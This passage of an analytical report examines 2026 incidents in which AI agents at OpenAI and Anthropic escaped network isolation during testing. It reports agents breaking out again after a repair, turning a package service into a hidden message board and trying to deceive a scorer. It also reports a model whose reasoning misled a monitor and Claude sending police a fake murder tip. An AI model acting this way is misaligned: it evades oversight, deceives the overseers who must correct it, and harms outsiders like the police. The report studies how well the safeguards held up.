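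Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not thought to mention forms. A rule that let the model read pages but not send anything would have covered forms too.

The model sent the fake murder tip to the Philadelphia police on July 18. Anthropic found it on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police the week it disclosed the incident publicly. The police called the delay unacceptable, according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). The police spam filter had flagged the tip, so it never reached the staff who vet such information.

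Other models had obtained data for free that normally costs money. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, adds that some had filed visa forms. Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal tests until it can confirm that its monitors reliably catch such behavior.

The spam filter worked as a general safeguard, even though its designers were probably thinking of junk messages rather than AI agents. Similarly, the public package registry's automatic security system removed Mythos 5's harmful package after about an hour. In both cases, an outside organization's ordinary defenses limited the damage before Anthropic knew anything was wrong.

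### Claims made in hindsight

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that safeguards they already had or have since built would have caught these incidents. OpenAI reports that its production classifiers would have flagged the agents' work in ExploitGym and that its tool-call reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Anthropic said in July that its production safeguards would have blocked the behavior it found.

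OpenAI's claim about its classifiers is the least useful of these. ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so classifiers that block hacking would have prevented the attack but also blocked honest attempts at the test. OpenAI will probably want to switch the classifiers off again when it tests future models.

The claim about monitoring comes from a replay of behavior that OpenAI had already studied and used to improve its monitors. A replay also assumes that the agents would have behaved the same way with a monitor running. In July the agents worked hard to deceive a scorer that they wrongly believed was reading their transcripts, so they might have tried to deceive a monitor if they had known about it.

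The replay also could not show whether staff would act on an alert. They failed to act on one in June, but OpenAI's new rules make that failure less likely.

Anthropic's later tests are more convincing because they include a failure. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behavior. The classifiers it uses with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the original incidents, and the reviewer in Claude Code would have blocked two. But new monitors that examine a model's reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 incident, which Anthropic considers the most worrying. The model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated, so the same mistaken belief caused both the model's misjudgment and the failure of a safeguard meant to check it. Claude Code's reviewer should be less prone to this error because it never receives the agent's explanations.

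Even a perfect score on three incidents would be weak evidence that a safeguard will catch future ones. The three were not a random sample of future incidents, since Anthropic developed its newer monitors after finding them. If they had been, a safeguard that misses 63% of such incidents would still catch all three about 5% of the time, so a perfect score could not rule out a miss rate that high.

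METR's investigation did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards or provide outside confirmation of OpenAI's claims. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Apollo Research's assessment of OpenAI's monitors may provide better evidence about monitoring. METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and employees.

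### OpenAI's next escape

An unplanned incident soon partly tested OpenAI's claims. On September 20, after OpenAI had spent two months working on its security, a research model in training gained limited internet access despite the network isolation. Monitors quickly flagged the problem for a person to review, whereas in July agents had been reaching the internet for more than 11 days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop them.

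This incident is the best evidence so far that OpenAI's monitoring has improved, because it involved a live model and an escape that OpenAI had not staged. But it is only one case, and OpenAI had built the new monitoring largely to detect agents reaching the internet. The incident is therefore little evidence of whether the monitoring would detect a new kind of failure.

The response also improved. The on-call staff had let the June run continue, but in September OpenAI paused work on its most capable models for 11 days.

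The barriers did less well, since a model got through them again. OpenAI had reported in August that some of the hardening was still under way, so the September 20 incident may not be a fair test of the finished design. It does show that OpenAI was right to expect some barriers to fail.

### What kind of surprise each failure was

A failure can be unforeseen because nobody knew how often it would happen, because it led to a known harm by a route nobody had listed, because it combined known parts in a new way, or because it caused a harm nobody had named. Most of the 2026 failures fit one of these categories fairly well, though some could reasonably go in two.

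| Failure | What nobody had foreseen | View it supports | View it counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents turned a package service into a message board | A new combination of known parts | Normal accidents | Stacked barriers |
| Staff let the run continue after the June alert | How often people misjudge a correct alert | Stacked barriers, which do not wait for a decision | Monitoring |
| Agents escaped again after the July repair | An unlisted route to a known harm | The pessimists' view | Anticipation |
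| Anthropic's offline tests were online | How often a setup is wrong | Anticipation | The pessimists' view |
| Mythos 5's reasoning misled a monitor | A new combination of known parts | The pessimists' view | Monitoring |
| Claude sent the police a false tip | A harm that nobody had named | Stacked barriers | Anticipation |
| A model in training escaped on September 20 | An unlisted route to a known harm | Monitoring | Stacked barriers |

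Anticipating failures looks more useful than the table suggests. Apart from the false tip, the harms were ordinary ones, such as break-ins and stolen data, which any analyst would have listed. Routine precautions could also have removed much of the danger. These would have included confirming that every task had a solution, testing whether the offline environments were really offline, and telling the models which systems they were allowed to attack. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to take all three. The incidents are still strong evidence against relying on anticipation alone, because OpenAI fixed the flaw it knew about in July and agents soon found another.

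The incidents are not a fair test of stacking independent barriers, because OpenAI's barriers shared an exception and Anthropic relied mostly on a single barrier. The most independent safeguards, such as the police spam filter and the package registry's security system, belonged to other organizations and did fairly well. A single company would find that independence hard to reproduce, since its barriers usually share some administrators and services.

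Monitoring has the most mixed record. It failed to prevent the July attack despite a correct alert in June, but it worked quickly in September. The main differences were that OpenAI's monitors covered training by then and that people acted on the alert. In Anthropic's cases, incidents went unnoticed for months where there was no monitoring.

Perrow's theory fits the message board well. OpenAI had introduced the package service partly to reduce contact with the outside world, but it became the agents' main way out. The guardrails that hindered Hugging Face's defenders are another example of safeguards interacting badly. However, the system was not tightly coupled. Two weeks passed between the June alert and the attack, which left plenty of time to stop the run, so the accident was avoidable even after it had begun.

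The pessimists' best evidence is that OpenAI's repaired service held for only 47 hours. The agents kept searching, found a flaw that neither OpenAI nor the service's developer had known about, and shared what they learned. Anthropic's incidents are much weaker evidence, because its models got in through an open connection using basic techniques, and a small model sent the false tip. The July agents were also easy to understand once someone looked, because they wrote openly about cheating and made little effort to deceive people. A more capable model that kept such plans out of its written reasoning would be a much harder test of the safeguards.
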